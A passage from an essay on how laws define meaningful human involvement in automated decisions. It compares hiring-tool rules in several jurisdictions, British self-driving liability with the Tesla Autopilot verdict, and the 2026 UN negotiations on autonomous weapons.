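The recruiter has full authority and may understand the ranking well, but she has looked at nothing else. Her review therefore fails California's second requirement and the British requirement that a reviewer consider the relevant data. Under New York's rules, the employer is relying on the ranking alone. Under the GDPR, the recruiter formally makes the decision, but the ranking determines it about as firmly as SCHUFA's score determined the outcome of OQ's loan application.

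Now suppose the company trains her, gives her all the applications, and has her read every one and treat the ranking as one consideration among several.

| Test | She sees only the ranked list | She reads every application |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR after SCHUFA | Very probably covered | Covered only if she still draws strongly on the ranking |
| United Kingdom | Covered | Not covered |
| California | Covered | Not covered |
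| New York City | Covered | Covered only if the ranking outweighs every other criterion or overrules her |
| Colorado | Covered | Covered if the ranking materially influences her |

The tests agree about the first arrangement but not the second. In Britain and California, competent human involvement removes the duties. Colorado's duties may still apply because they, like those in the EU AI Act, depend on how much the software influences the decision.

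Many employers will do something in between, such as reading the first fifty applications properly and skimming the rest. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* has a similar case study, in which software marks candidates green, amber or red. The hiring manager reads the green applications but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the rejections of the red candidates are solely automated, even though a human clicked the button each time. In the same process, a human may have made the decisions about the green candidates.

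### The attraction of a token reviewer

If a recruiter spends three minutes on each of a thousand applications, the work takes fifty hours. At five seconds each, it takes less than an hour and a half. Both would count as human decisions under a rule that only required a person to be present, and most companies would choose the faster review.

Lawyers describe this choice openly. An article in the National Law Review tells organisations that they can use these tools without triggering California's definition, and so avoid "burdensome compliance activities", if there is enough human involvement. This is proper advice, and the article also sets out the three requirements and predicts that fairly senior people will probably do the reviewing. But a company that reads it will want to know how little senior time is enough, and the regulations don't specify an amount.

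British evidence suggests that many employers misjudge whether their tools assist or decide, or don't look at the question very closely. In March 2026 the ICO reported on its work with more than thirty employers, a figure given in A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Most thought their recruitment tools only supported human decisions. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that hiring managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates, and its *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers are probably making solely automated decisions. The sample is too small to give a national rate. Zinc, which sells background checks, surveyed 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff and found that 37% automated rejections entirely, though a vendor's survey deserves some caution.

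Britain's reform gives employers less reason to pretend that a person makes the decision. An employer can admit that software rejects the low scorers, provide the safeguards and save the fifty hours, and the ICO presents this as a legitimate choice. However, applicants lose the protection of a general prohibition. A legislator who keeps a strict rule for automated decisions gives employers more reason to disguise them, and must therefore be able to find out what reviewers actually do.

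### What happened in New York

Under New York's law, employers decide for themselves whether a rule about human involvement applies to them. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers, as job applicants would, for the documents that the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5% of the total, and notices to candidates from 13.

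The study does not show that the 95% of employers without an audit report were breaking the law. An employer without a report might not use a scoring tool, might use one but have concluded, rightly or wrongly, that the score never outweighs the other criteria, or might be ignoring the law. Nobody outside the company can tell which, because the law doesn't require employers to state publicly that they are exempt. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". It is a more damaging finding for the law's design than a high rate of violations would have been, because a city can fine violators it can identify.

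The published audits may also make the tools look fairer than they are. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. US employment regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and nearly all the ratios in the published audits were above it. The tools may treat groups that evenly, but an employer with a poor result also has a good reason to decide that its recruiters make the decisions and that it therefore need not publish the audit.

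The New York State Comptroller's audit of the city's enforcement, published in December 2025, provided similar evidence. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about these tools. The low number is not very surprising, since applicants who never learn that software ranked them would not know to complain.

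### Canada sets human involvement by impact

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers systems that assist human decision-makers as well as systems that replace them, so a department cannot avoid the directive by adding a human reviewer. The department first assesses how much harm the decisions could do, and the result determines how much a human must be involved.

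The assessment is a questionnaire covering topics including the people affected, the data and how easily somebody could reverse the decision. The score is a percentage of the maximum, and each quarter of the range corresponds to a level.

| Level | Score | Likely impact | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system may decide by itself |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | The system may decide by itself |
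| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse and continuing | A human must make the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and permanent | A human must make the final decision |

A benefits office could let software approve a small one-off payment but would probably need an official to end somebody's disability pension, even if the same software handled both. The duty to have human control here depends on the decision's impact. Whether the system only assists a decision-maker is one factor in the impact score, but it doesn't determine the result.

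This means a department gains nothing from token human involvement when it works out whether the rules apply. The incentive to game the rules shifts to the questionnaire, which the department fills in about its own project. The scoring also rewards precautions such as consultation and testing. A department that earns at least 80% of the points available for these can deduct 15% from its impact score. A system that scores 55% would then drop from level III to level II and could decide without a human. Precautions may well make mistakes less likely, but they do little to reduce the harm from a wrong decision, so it is odd that they can remove the requirement for a human to decide.

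Departments have to publish their assessments, so critics have something to check, which applicants in New York do not. But the directive binds only federal bodies, not banks or private employers.

### Decisions reserved to people

Some laws forbid software to make a particular decision. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, does this for health insurance. Insurers may use software when reviewing requests for treatment, but the software may not deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it is not medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may do that, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

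The rule applies only to denials, so an insurer can still let software approve a request. That makes sense if the aim is to protect patients, who seldom need a doctor to review an approval. It also limits the cost of human review, because doctors spend their time on requests that may be denied. The dignity argument would support the same asymmetry, since few people feel wronged when a machine decides in their favor.

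This law requires insurers to involve a doctor, so involving one does not take an insurer outside its scope. The insurer breaches the law if the doctor doesn't read the file.

Reviewers may still be tempted to skip the reading. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for ProPublica in 2023, before the Act, that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed off denials in batches after a computer program flagged the claims. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the process sped up payment to doctors for routine procedures and that the reporting was misleading. A human had formally made each decision. California's law would have helped these patients more than requiring only a doctor's signature, because it specifies what the doctor has to consider.

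Legislators have also begun to reserve decisions about work for humans. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account. It would cover deactivations like those Uber's drivers challenged under Article 22, and the drivers would no longer have to argue that a decision was solely automated to establish that a human should have made it.

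California's SB 947 draws the line less clearly. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) records that Governor Newsom signed it in September 2026, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. The word "solely" has caused much trouble in Article 22 and could do so here, since an employer whose manager signs whatever the system recommends could argue that it has not relied on the system alone. The bill's drafters seem to have expected this, because an employer that relies *primarily* on such a system must also arrange a human review, notify the worker and give access to the data, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the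 Trigger* (2026).

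## How responsibility passes from driver to vehicle

In a partly automated car, control can pass between the driver and the vehicle several times in one journey, and a few seconds may determine who is responsible for a crash. Traffic law therefore has to specify when the driver stops being responsible and when they become responsible again.

### What the six levels measure

Most discussion of automated driving uses a scale called J3016, which the engineering standards body SAE International first published in 2014. The 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, has six levels that describe who performs the "dynamic driving task". This task includes steering, controlling speed and watching the road, but not choosing the destination.

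| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over if something goes wrong | Where the system may operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | Driver and system (the system does one of the two) | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2: Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
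| 3: Conditional automation | System | System | The user, when the system asks | Limited conditions |
| 4: High automation | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5: Full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a person could reasonably drive |

The law usually draws the line between Levels 2 and 3, because that is where the job of watching the road passes from the driver to the car. At Level 2, the driver may not be steering but has to catch every mistake the car makes. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* describes this driver as ready to take control "with or without warning". At Level 3, the person may attend to something else until the car signals them to take over. A court could hardly blame someone for not seeing a cyclist if the law had allowed them to read a book at the time. Such a person would not meet Matthias's condition for responsibility.

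SAE's own summary of its levels, *Automated driving*, calls them "technical rather than legal", and SAE did not design them to assign liability. Each country has to decide what legal duties follow from them. Where the legislature has not done so, the person behind the wheel of a Level 3 car may still have all the duties of an ordinary driver.

The levels also don't measure how well a car drives. A Level 2 system might cross a city for an hour, through roundabouts and roadworks, without a mistake, while a Level 3 system might only be able to keep its lane in slow motorway traffic. Yet the Level 2 driver is responsible for the whole journey, and the Level 3 user can watch a film, because the manufacturer designed the Level 3 system to work with nobody watching the road.

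Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains that a level applies to a feature, not the whole car. One vehicle can therefore be at Level 3 on the motorway and at Level 2 after the exit. The same page distinguishes trips on which a person must drive if prompted "in order to maintain safety" from trips on which they must do so in order to reach their destination. If the person falls asleep, somebody may get hurt on the first kind of trip, whereas on the second the car parks and the person arrives late.

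Manufacturers have a reason to keep even an excellent system at Level 2, because the driver then remains responsible for what it does. Employers have a similar incentive to appoint a token reviewer, but here the reviewer is the customer. As the system gets better at driving, the driver has less to do and finds it harder to keep watching.

### The British transfer of liability

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines autonomous travel in a way that roughly matches the boundary between SAE Levels 2 and 3, though it does not use the SAE levels. A vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A Level 2 car does not meet this definition, however well it drives, because its driver must be ready to intervene immediately, but a Level 3 car can because its user only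 has to intervene after a warning period.

To be authorised, a car must be able to travel not only autonomously but also safely and legally in the places and circumstances for which its maker wants approval. The Act requires the government's safety principles to aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. The Act therefore uses both of the ideas that compete elsewhere in AI law. It uses human control to determine who is responsible for the driving, and the car's capability to determine whether that responsibility can legally pass from the driver.

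Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally a company, which is listed on a public register and has general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to meet the test. If the car commits a traffic infraction, the transport secretary can restrict, suspend or withdraw the authorisation, which could end automated driving for every car of that type at once. The company does not go to court for careless driving as a motorist would.

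The person in the driver's seat becomes the "user-in-charge" when the self-driving feature is on and they are in a position to take control but are not doing so. Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, gives this person immunity from offences that arise from the way the car drives. A user-in-charge can still commit an offence by being drunk or unlicensed, by leaving the car where it has stopped illegally, or by not paying a toll. They also lose the immunity if they tamper with the equipment to make the car drive itself where it is not authorised to.

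Some authorised features, such as those in a driverless taxi, will need no user-in-charge. A licensed operator must then detect and deal with problems during the journey. Anyone who lets a car travel with nobody in a position to control it, and without this approval and oversight, commits an offence. A driver who climbs into the back seat of a Level 2 car could face two years in prison, or life if the car kills somebody.

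British motorists could not yet rely on the immunity in autumn 2026. The transport secretary cannot authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament have approved the safety principles, and these were still a draft when ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) appeared in September. The government has said it expects to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027. The part on permits for passenger services took effect first, on 15 May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). Companies were testing cars in London and hoped to carry passengers before the end of the year, but the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) found in October that nobody had yet launched a fully autonomous passenger service in Europe.

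### One crash, second by second

When a car with a user-in-charge is about to reach the limits of what it can handle, it may issue a *transition demand* for the person to take control by the end of a set period. The Act requires this period to be long enough for the person to prepare and take over, but doesn't specify a number of seconds. The car must keep driving safely and legally in the meantime. When the period ends, it must give another alert, and it must deal safely with a person who never responds.

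Suppose an authorised car is travelling at 60 miles per hour on a motorway while the woman in the driver's seat reads a magazine. The car cannot handle the roadworks ahead, so it issues a transition demand, giving her ten seconds to take control. The car will cover about 270 metres in that time. Who is responsible for a collision depends on when and how it happens.

| Time after the demand | What happens | Who answers for the driving |
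|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds before it | The car changes lanes and hits a van while she reads | The company |
| 5 seconds | The car hits the van before she has looked up | The company, because her immunity lasts for the whole period |
| 8 seconds | She took the wheel a second ago, but the car had already pulled out too close to the van | The company, if she drove as well as a careful and competent driver could have |
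| 9 seconds | She is in control and steers into the van by mistake | She does |
| 12 seconds | She never took over; the car slows to a stop as designed, and the van runs into it | She may, as a driver who failed to act |
| 12 seconds | She never took over, and the car carries on into the roadworks at full speed | The company, because the car failed to deal safely with her silence |

At 12 seconds she has lost her immunity and the law treats her as a driver, but not as having chosen what the car did. A prosecutor would still have to show that doing nothing was an offence, and somebody who had suffered a stroke would presumably have a defence.

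She has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the ten seconds had not run out. If she argues instead that the car mishandled her failure to respond, she needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. In either case the best evidence is the car's log, which the company is likely to hold. The Act lets the government require companies to collect and share such data, and the scheme would be hard to operate without it.

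These rules cover criminal offences. For compensation, an earlier British law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, generally makes the insurer pay the victim first when a car was driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim does not have to wait for a dispute over fault to be settled.

### How long people take to respond

Researchers usually measure takeover times in driving simulators. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 people travel at 70 miles per hour on a simulated motorway and asked them at various points to resume control. There was no emergency, and they could take as long as they liked. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do and about 6.1 seconds when they were reading. Individual times ranged from just under 2 seconds to almost 26.

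The slowest drivers matter more here than the median driver. A ten-second period would have been enough for most of these drivers, but a company that sells a million cars will have many customers who need longer. A longer period helps only if the car can predict the problem. It may be able to predict a motorway exit several minutes ahead, but not a mattress falling off a lorry.

Drivers can also have both hands back on the wheel before they are driving well. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) found that people needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after automated driving. *"Take over!"* (Gold and colleagues, 2013) compared warnings given 5 and 7 seconds before an obstacle. With less time, people reacted faster but generally drove worse. A short average takeover time may therefore mean only that the researchers gave people little warning.

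Simulator studies are also limited because participants cannot get hurt and know that something will probably happen. Drivers might respond more slowly after two hundred uneventful commutes, but real danger may make them more alert, and experience with a particular car should help.

The measurements suggest that a person is a reasonable fallback for a planned handover but a poor one for a sudden failure. Regulators seem to have reached the same conclusion, since the British Act does not let a car rely entirely on its user. SAE International's *J3016* (2016) notes that a Level 3 system able to do all the driving may not be able to cope by itself when something fails. A car that can always stop safely when its user does not respond meets part of the definition of Level 4.

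### Germany and the United Nations rules

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to let drivers take their attention off the road while an approved system drives. They are still legally the driver and must stay alert enough to take over without delay, both when the car signals them to and when obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer handle the driving.

The German scheme differs from the British one mainly in requiring drivers to notice obvious trouble. If every other car is swerving around a wreck and the automated car gives no warning, a German driver who goes on reading may be at fault, while a British user-in-charge would be immune. The German rule means the driver may notice a danger the car has missed, but it leaves drivers unsure how much attention they must pay. A 2021 amendment also allows driverless vehicles in approved areas, provided that a human "technical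 supervisor" can remotely switch them off and approve manoeuvres.

The EU, the UK and Japan apply the United Nations vehicle regulations, but the United States does not. These regulations cover how manufacturers build cars and leave liability to each country. Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping, a Level 3 function, at up to 130 kilometres per hour on suitable roads. After signalling the driver to take over, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins an emergency stop, though it can begin sooner after a severe failure. Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems, which leave the driver responsible, and requires the car to check that the driver is paying attention. A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems was due for a vote in June 2026 and would take effect in early 2027 at the earliest.

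### Autopilot and the Florida verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system that steers and controls speed. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's limit of 45 miles per hour for that road and raised the speed to 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was severely injured.

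The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) gives the details. About 66 seconds before the crash, the dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while McGee was overriding it. The car later detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Chevrolet, but did not sound an alarm or brake. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds and some 46 metres before impact. The fastest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took longer than 1.65 seconds to resume control.

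At Level 2, though, no handover was needed, because McGee had been responsible the whole time. He accepted this, testifying that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that it was his job to react to stop signs. But he also said he had thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle.

The families sued Tesla over the product's design and warnings, a separate matter from who was driving. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* identifies two main complaints about the design. The first is that Tesla's manual said the steering feature was only for limited-access highways, yet the car let McGee use it on a two-lane country road. The second is that the car's checks on driver attention were weak. In three months McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", which switched Autopilot off for inattention, and he often restored it by pulling over and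 shifting into park and then back into drive. He had already received one strikeout on that journey.

The plaintiffs also attacked Tesla's marketing. A Tesla commercial had claimed that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, had found the name "Autopilot" misleading because it suggests that drivers are not in control. The evidence that the name contributed to this crash is weaker. Nothing showed that McGee had seen the commercial, and one of the plaintiffs' experts conceded that she had no empirical data showing that the term confused users. In a German survey that Tesla commissioned, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought that the car could drive itself, a small share that would still amount to many people on the road.

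In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla owed $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that this was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal crash involving Autopilot, and that Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026.

Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported it in a brief, *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), arguing that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash and that the verdict punishes a company for adding a safety feature that a reckless driver misused. It also argues that braking for hazards outside the lane would have made cars stop for nonexistent threats. Florida's attorney general asked the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation,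 about $128 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

The Chamber's argument is strongest on automatic braking, where there is a real trade-off, and weaker on the strikeouts. Tesla had a record of this driver repeatedly ignoring warnings, and a longer lock-out would not have needed a new sensor. If a manufacturer's safety case depends on a human supervisor, it seems fair to ask what the manufacturer did when it learned that the driver was not filling that role.

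Tesla has also renamed its more advanced Level 2 system in Europe, from "Full Self-Driving" to "Tesla Assisted Driving". Salisbury (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*, describes the change as a way to win votes for EU-wide approval, after Germany's transport minister called the old name misleading. From 7 January 2027, companies marketing to British users may not describe a car as "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous" unless the government has listed or authorised it as able to drive itself. They may still advertise "autonomous emergency braking", since that describes a single feature. The British rule may help buyers who take a name literally, but it would probably have made little difference to McGee, who knew his car was not self-driving and stopped watching the road anyway.

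## Limits on weapons that act without human intervention

When an authorised British car drives itself, responsibility for the driving passes from the person inside to a company. Governments discussing autonomous weapons mostly want the states and people who use them to remain responsible, even if nobody takes part at the moment of attack. These governments have therefore had to work out what users must decide beforehand and how much users must still be able to change after launching the weapon.

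The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and booby traps. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks to 2013, when the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts. A Group of Governmental Experts now conducts the talks. It decides by consensus, so one government can block a text. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, says in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group spent 30 days in formal session between 2024 and 2026 trying to agree on "elements of an instrument".

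### Which weapons count as autonomous

*Rolling text* (2025), the GGE on LAWS's December draft, covered any weapon system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. That is, the weapon recognises something as a possible target, picks it and attacks it. A weapon is still covered if an operator sets the target's characteristics beforehand, for example by specifying a particular type of tank.

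The definition draws the line between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. It excludes a missile battery that can fire only after an officer approves, but covers one that fires unless the officer stops it. The second battery is covered even if the officer is watching closely, because it can attack without any intervention.

The word "identify" was added late. An earlier draft mentioned only selecting and engaging targets, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes the dispute in September 2025, when a few delegations insisted on including identification. The addition probably narrows the category. If a soldier marks ten vehicles as possible targets and the weapon chooses among them, a government could argue that the weapon falls outside the category because a human identified the targets.

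The experts formally adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. Under paragraph 25, a system belongs to the category if it can perform the same three functions without operator intervention. The new text adds that the attack happens "in a way that results in loss of life" and describes the system's parts only as "operating together".

According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained a few hours before this wording was adopted that it classifies a system by what it is capable of doing, whatever its designers intended it for. On that reading, a gun with an automatic mode and an approval mode is in the category even when its crew uses only the approval mode, because "capability" in the definition means the ability to act alone.

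In den Bosch also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets". If the people planning an attack have picked out a particular formation, they have chosen the targets themselves, and the weapon falls outside the category. If they have only described a class of target and the weapon selects which members of that class to attack, the weapon stays in the category. So a drone sent to find launchers of a certain type is in the category, but one sent after four launchers of that type that its crew found on video apparently is not.

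The legal scholar Aurel Sari, in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), thinks the new wording leaves it unclear which components count as part of a system. The December draft required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded a weather station that only sends data to a missile battery. The new phrase, "operating together", could include any sensor in a network that might feed a targeting decision. States would then arguably have to give such sensors the legal review that international law requires for new weapons. In den Bosch told delegates that the new phrase means the same as the old one, but Sari considers this open to question.

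### Control during the attack and control beforehand

The group defined autonomous weapons by whether anyone has to intervene at the moment of attack. A weapon that meets this definition is not automatically illegal. The group's rules on when armed forces may use such weapons rely on a different idea of control, based largely on limits that people set in advance.

In den Bosch put the choice to delegations in 2025, in questions that Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reprints. Does the law always require direct control while a weapon selects and engages a target? Or can people sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the weapon starts to select anything? The December draft took the second view. It listed these measures, among others:

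- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission without human intervention
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself.

These measures are meant to help commanders follow international humanitarian law, the law that governs the conduct of war. The law requires commanders to distinguish between military targets and civilians, to refrain from attacks that would cause civilian harm out of proportion to the expected military advantage, and to take precautions. The draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons if nobody could anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as the law requires.

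The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this body of law, partly accepts the indirect approach. Its delegate told the group's last session that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over a weapon, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The law does require people to control the weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack.

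Singapore's delegate argued that when missiles are seconds away, nobody has time to consider each one, so a rule requiring human approval would amount to a ban on automatic air defence. The same argument applies to emergency braking in cars. It is much weaker for a drone that hunts for targets over several hours, because the attacker's choice of method creates the time pressure.

### One hour over a small area, and two hundred approvals

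A loitering munition is a small aircraft that circles an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Suppose a commander launches one to destroy a mobile air-defence radar. It is set to fly for at most an hour inside a square three kilometres wide, attack only that type of radar, and strike only once. If it finds nothing, it ditches and disarms itself. The commander's staff spent the morning studying the square and found one farm in it.

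An officer reviews a list of 200 buildings to attack, which software has compiled from drone footage and intercepted phone data. Aircraft will bomb only the buildings the officer approves. At 20 seconds per building, the review takes about 67 minutes.

| | Loitering munition | Machine-made target list |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the particular target | The munition, within the commander's limits | The software proposes it and the officer approves |
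| Position of the human | On the loop if the crew can call it off, otherwise out of the loop | In the loop |
| Within the CCW definition | Yes | No, if nothing can strike without approval |
| Time for human judgement | A morning for the whole square | 20 seconds for each building |
| Main danger | Something changes after launch | The list is wrong and the officer cannot tell |

The weapon in the regulated category may well give the commander more control than the officer has. The commander knows what is in the square and has limited the damage to one explosion. The officer formally makes every decision but may have no way of discovering that a building on the list became a clinic last year, and in that case has only nominal control.

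The comparison holds only if the limits are tight. If the same munition had ten hours and a square 100 kilometres wide, it would search more than a thousand times the area, too much for anyone to check in a morning. Time matters too, because even with a one-hour limit, the radar could drive into the farmyard after 50 minutes. A link that lets the crew cancel the attack would help if somebody is watching and the enemy has not jammed it.

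The drafts set no maximum for the time or the area, so a government could accept every item on the list and still let its weapons search a whole country. The ICRC's delegate pointed out that the measures were general and prescribed no thresholds, which was an argument for making all of them compulsory.

Defenders of the definition can reply that humanitarian law already requires an officer who receives a list of targets from software to do everything feasible to verify them. A treaty on autonomous weapons that also covered target-finding software would have to cover much ordinary intelligence work. That is a fair reason to leave such software out of the definition, but not to assume that an attack outside the definition is under better control.

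### How "meaningful human control" lost its first word

In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 began to argue that every individual attack must remain under "meaningful human control". The phrase became popular at the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons the following year. With it, governments that disagreed about these weapons could still agree that humans had to keep some role. The word "meaningful" excluded a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on, but nobody had to specify what else it excluded. That helped the phrase spread and later made it easy to criticize as vague.

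The United States preferred a phrase from its own policy, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People can exercise judgment when they design a weapon or plan an attack, whereas "control" suggests operating the weapon directly.

The CCW drafts combined judgement and control. Digital Watch reports that by November 2024 the text would have prohibited systems that operate without context-appropriate human judgement and control. The December 2025 draft kept the phrase but moved it out of the prohibitions, describing such judgement and control as "needed" to ensure that the use of a weapon is lawful. The July 2026 draft dropped "context-appropriate", and in the last week negotiators reversed the order to "control and human judgment".

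The delegates argued about this reversal at length because, in the new order, "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". Pakistan's delegate warned that the new phrase could be read to mean that a machine could control itself. Norway was very sceptical of the change, and Sri Lanka thought it could reduce people to administrative overseers of a technical process. Israel supported the change because the old order could suggest that someone must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force needs, and that the judgement is what must remain human.

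The British point has some merit, since a geofence that stops a drone at a border is a form of control that nobody has to watch. But a person sets that border, as Pakistan also pointed out, so "human control" describes the geofence well enough. The change matters mainly because a government could later cite it to argue that technical safeguards are sufficient.

Belgium's delegate reminded the meeting that states that first wanted "meaningful human control" had already compromised by accepting "human judgment and control". On 1 September, during the session, the Turkish peace organisation Peacemomo and a German political foundation held an event about "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'", according to the programme listed by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office. The ICRC has kept the phrase "meaningful human control" and used it again in November in the title of *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

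### What negotiators cut in 2026

The draft did not simply shrink from December to September. Some provisions appeared in the summer and disappeared again in the last days.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Became "control and human judgment" |
| Applicable law | International law, in particular humanitarian law | Narrowed to the law that applies in armed conflict |
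| Ethics | Commanders ensure due regard for ethical considerations | Cut |
| Making and transferring weapons | States refrain from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law | Cut on 3 September |
| Design and development | Must take the prohibitions and measures into account | References cut |
| Type of target | Restricted to military objects | Missing from the July draft; the ICRC asked for a stricter version |
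| Number of engagements | One of the limits on the scale of an operation | Missing from the Chair's proposal in the last week; Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked for it back |
| Changes to the mission | The system cannot make significant ones without human intervention | Kept in some form, with disagreement about its meaning |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Not listed | Added by July, then cut |

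Human Rights Watch lists the cuts to the text on ethics, design and development, and predictability and related qualities, and blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States". Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute. Nicole van Rooijen, director of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, also accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the agreement, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

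The transcripts show more mixed positions. Israel asked to remove the reference to ethical considerations, and China asked to shorten the same clause. China also found the limits on duration and area too restrictive and wanted to keep only the limit on types of target. The United States, Israel and China all had problems with the clause on changes to the mission. Israel thought the mission could lawfully be updated within fixed constraints without a human authorising each change. Belgium had the opposite worry, that "a human" might be an employee of the manufacturer, far from the battlefield and its chain of command.

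In den Bosch removed the paragraph on making and transferring weapons. He explained in another United Nations transcript that some delegations would not accept "shall", which belongs in treaties, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted the removal. As a result, the agreed elements focus mainly on how armed forces use a weapon and cover less of what happens before they acquire it.

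The change to the applicable law may be smaller than Human Rights Watch suggests when it describes a narrowing from all international law to humanitarian law alone. In den Bosch summarised the adopted text as requiring compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", which the United States had proposed. Norway's delegate thought this meant much the same as the previous wording, since it would include human rights law to the extent that it applies in war. The new wording does leave out police forces, which could buy the same weapons.

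### What "control and human judgment" requires

Under the agreed text, complying with the law requires control and human judgement. The text describes how people exercise them and lists relevant measures. It does not require anyone to approve each attack, and because it is not a treaty, it creates no obligations by itself.

Governments interpret human control differently, even as a guide. Türkiye stated for the record before the adoption that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase. It added that the clause on changes to the mission still allows autonomous functions within limits that a human authorised earlier. Australia similarly regards control as a means of complying with humanitarian law, not as a separate duty. On this view, a state that believes it already follows the law has nothing to change.

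The most important disagreement in the last week was about what happens after launch. In den Bosch had proposed that people could control a weapon directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the anticipated effects that the attack would be lawful. Pakistan's delegate objected that a commander could then satisfy the rule with a good-faith prediction, whatever the weapon later did. The delegate distinguished acting with care, which is a standard of conduct, from the ability to act, which a careful commander may lack. Norway pointed to the duty of constant care for civilians, which can require a commander to reconsider when circumstances change.

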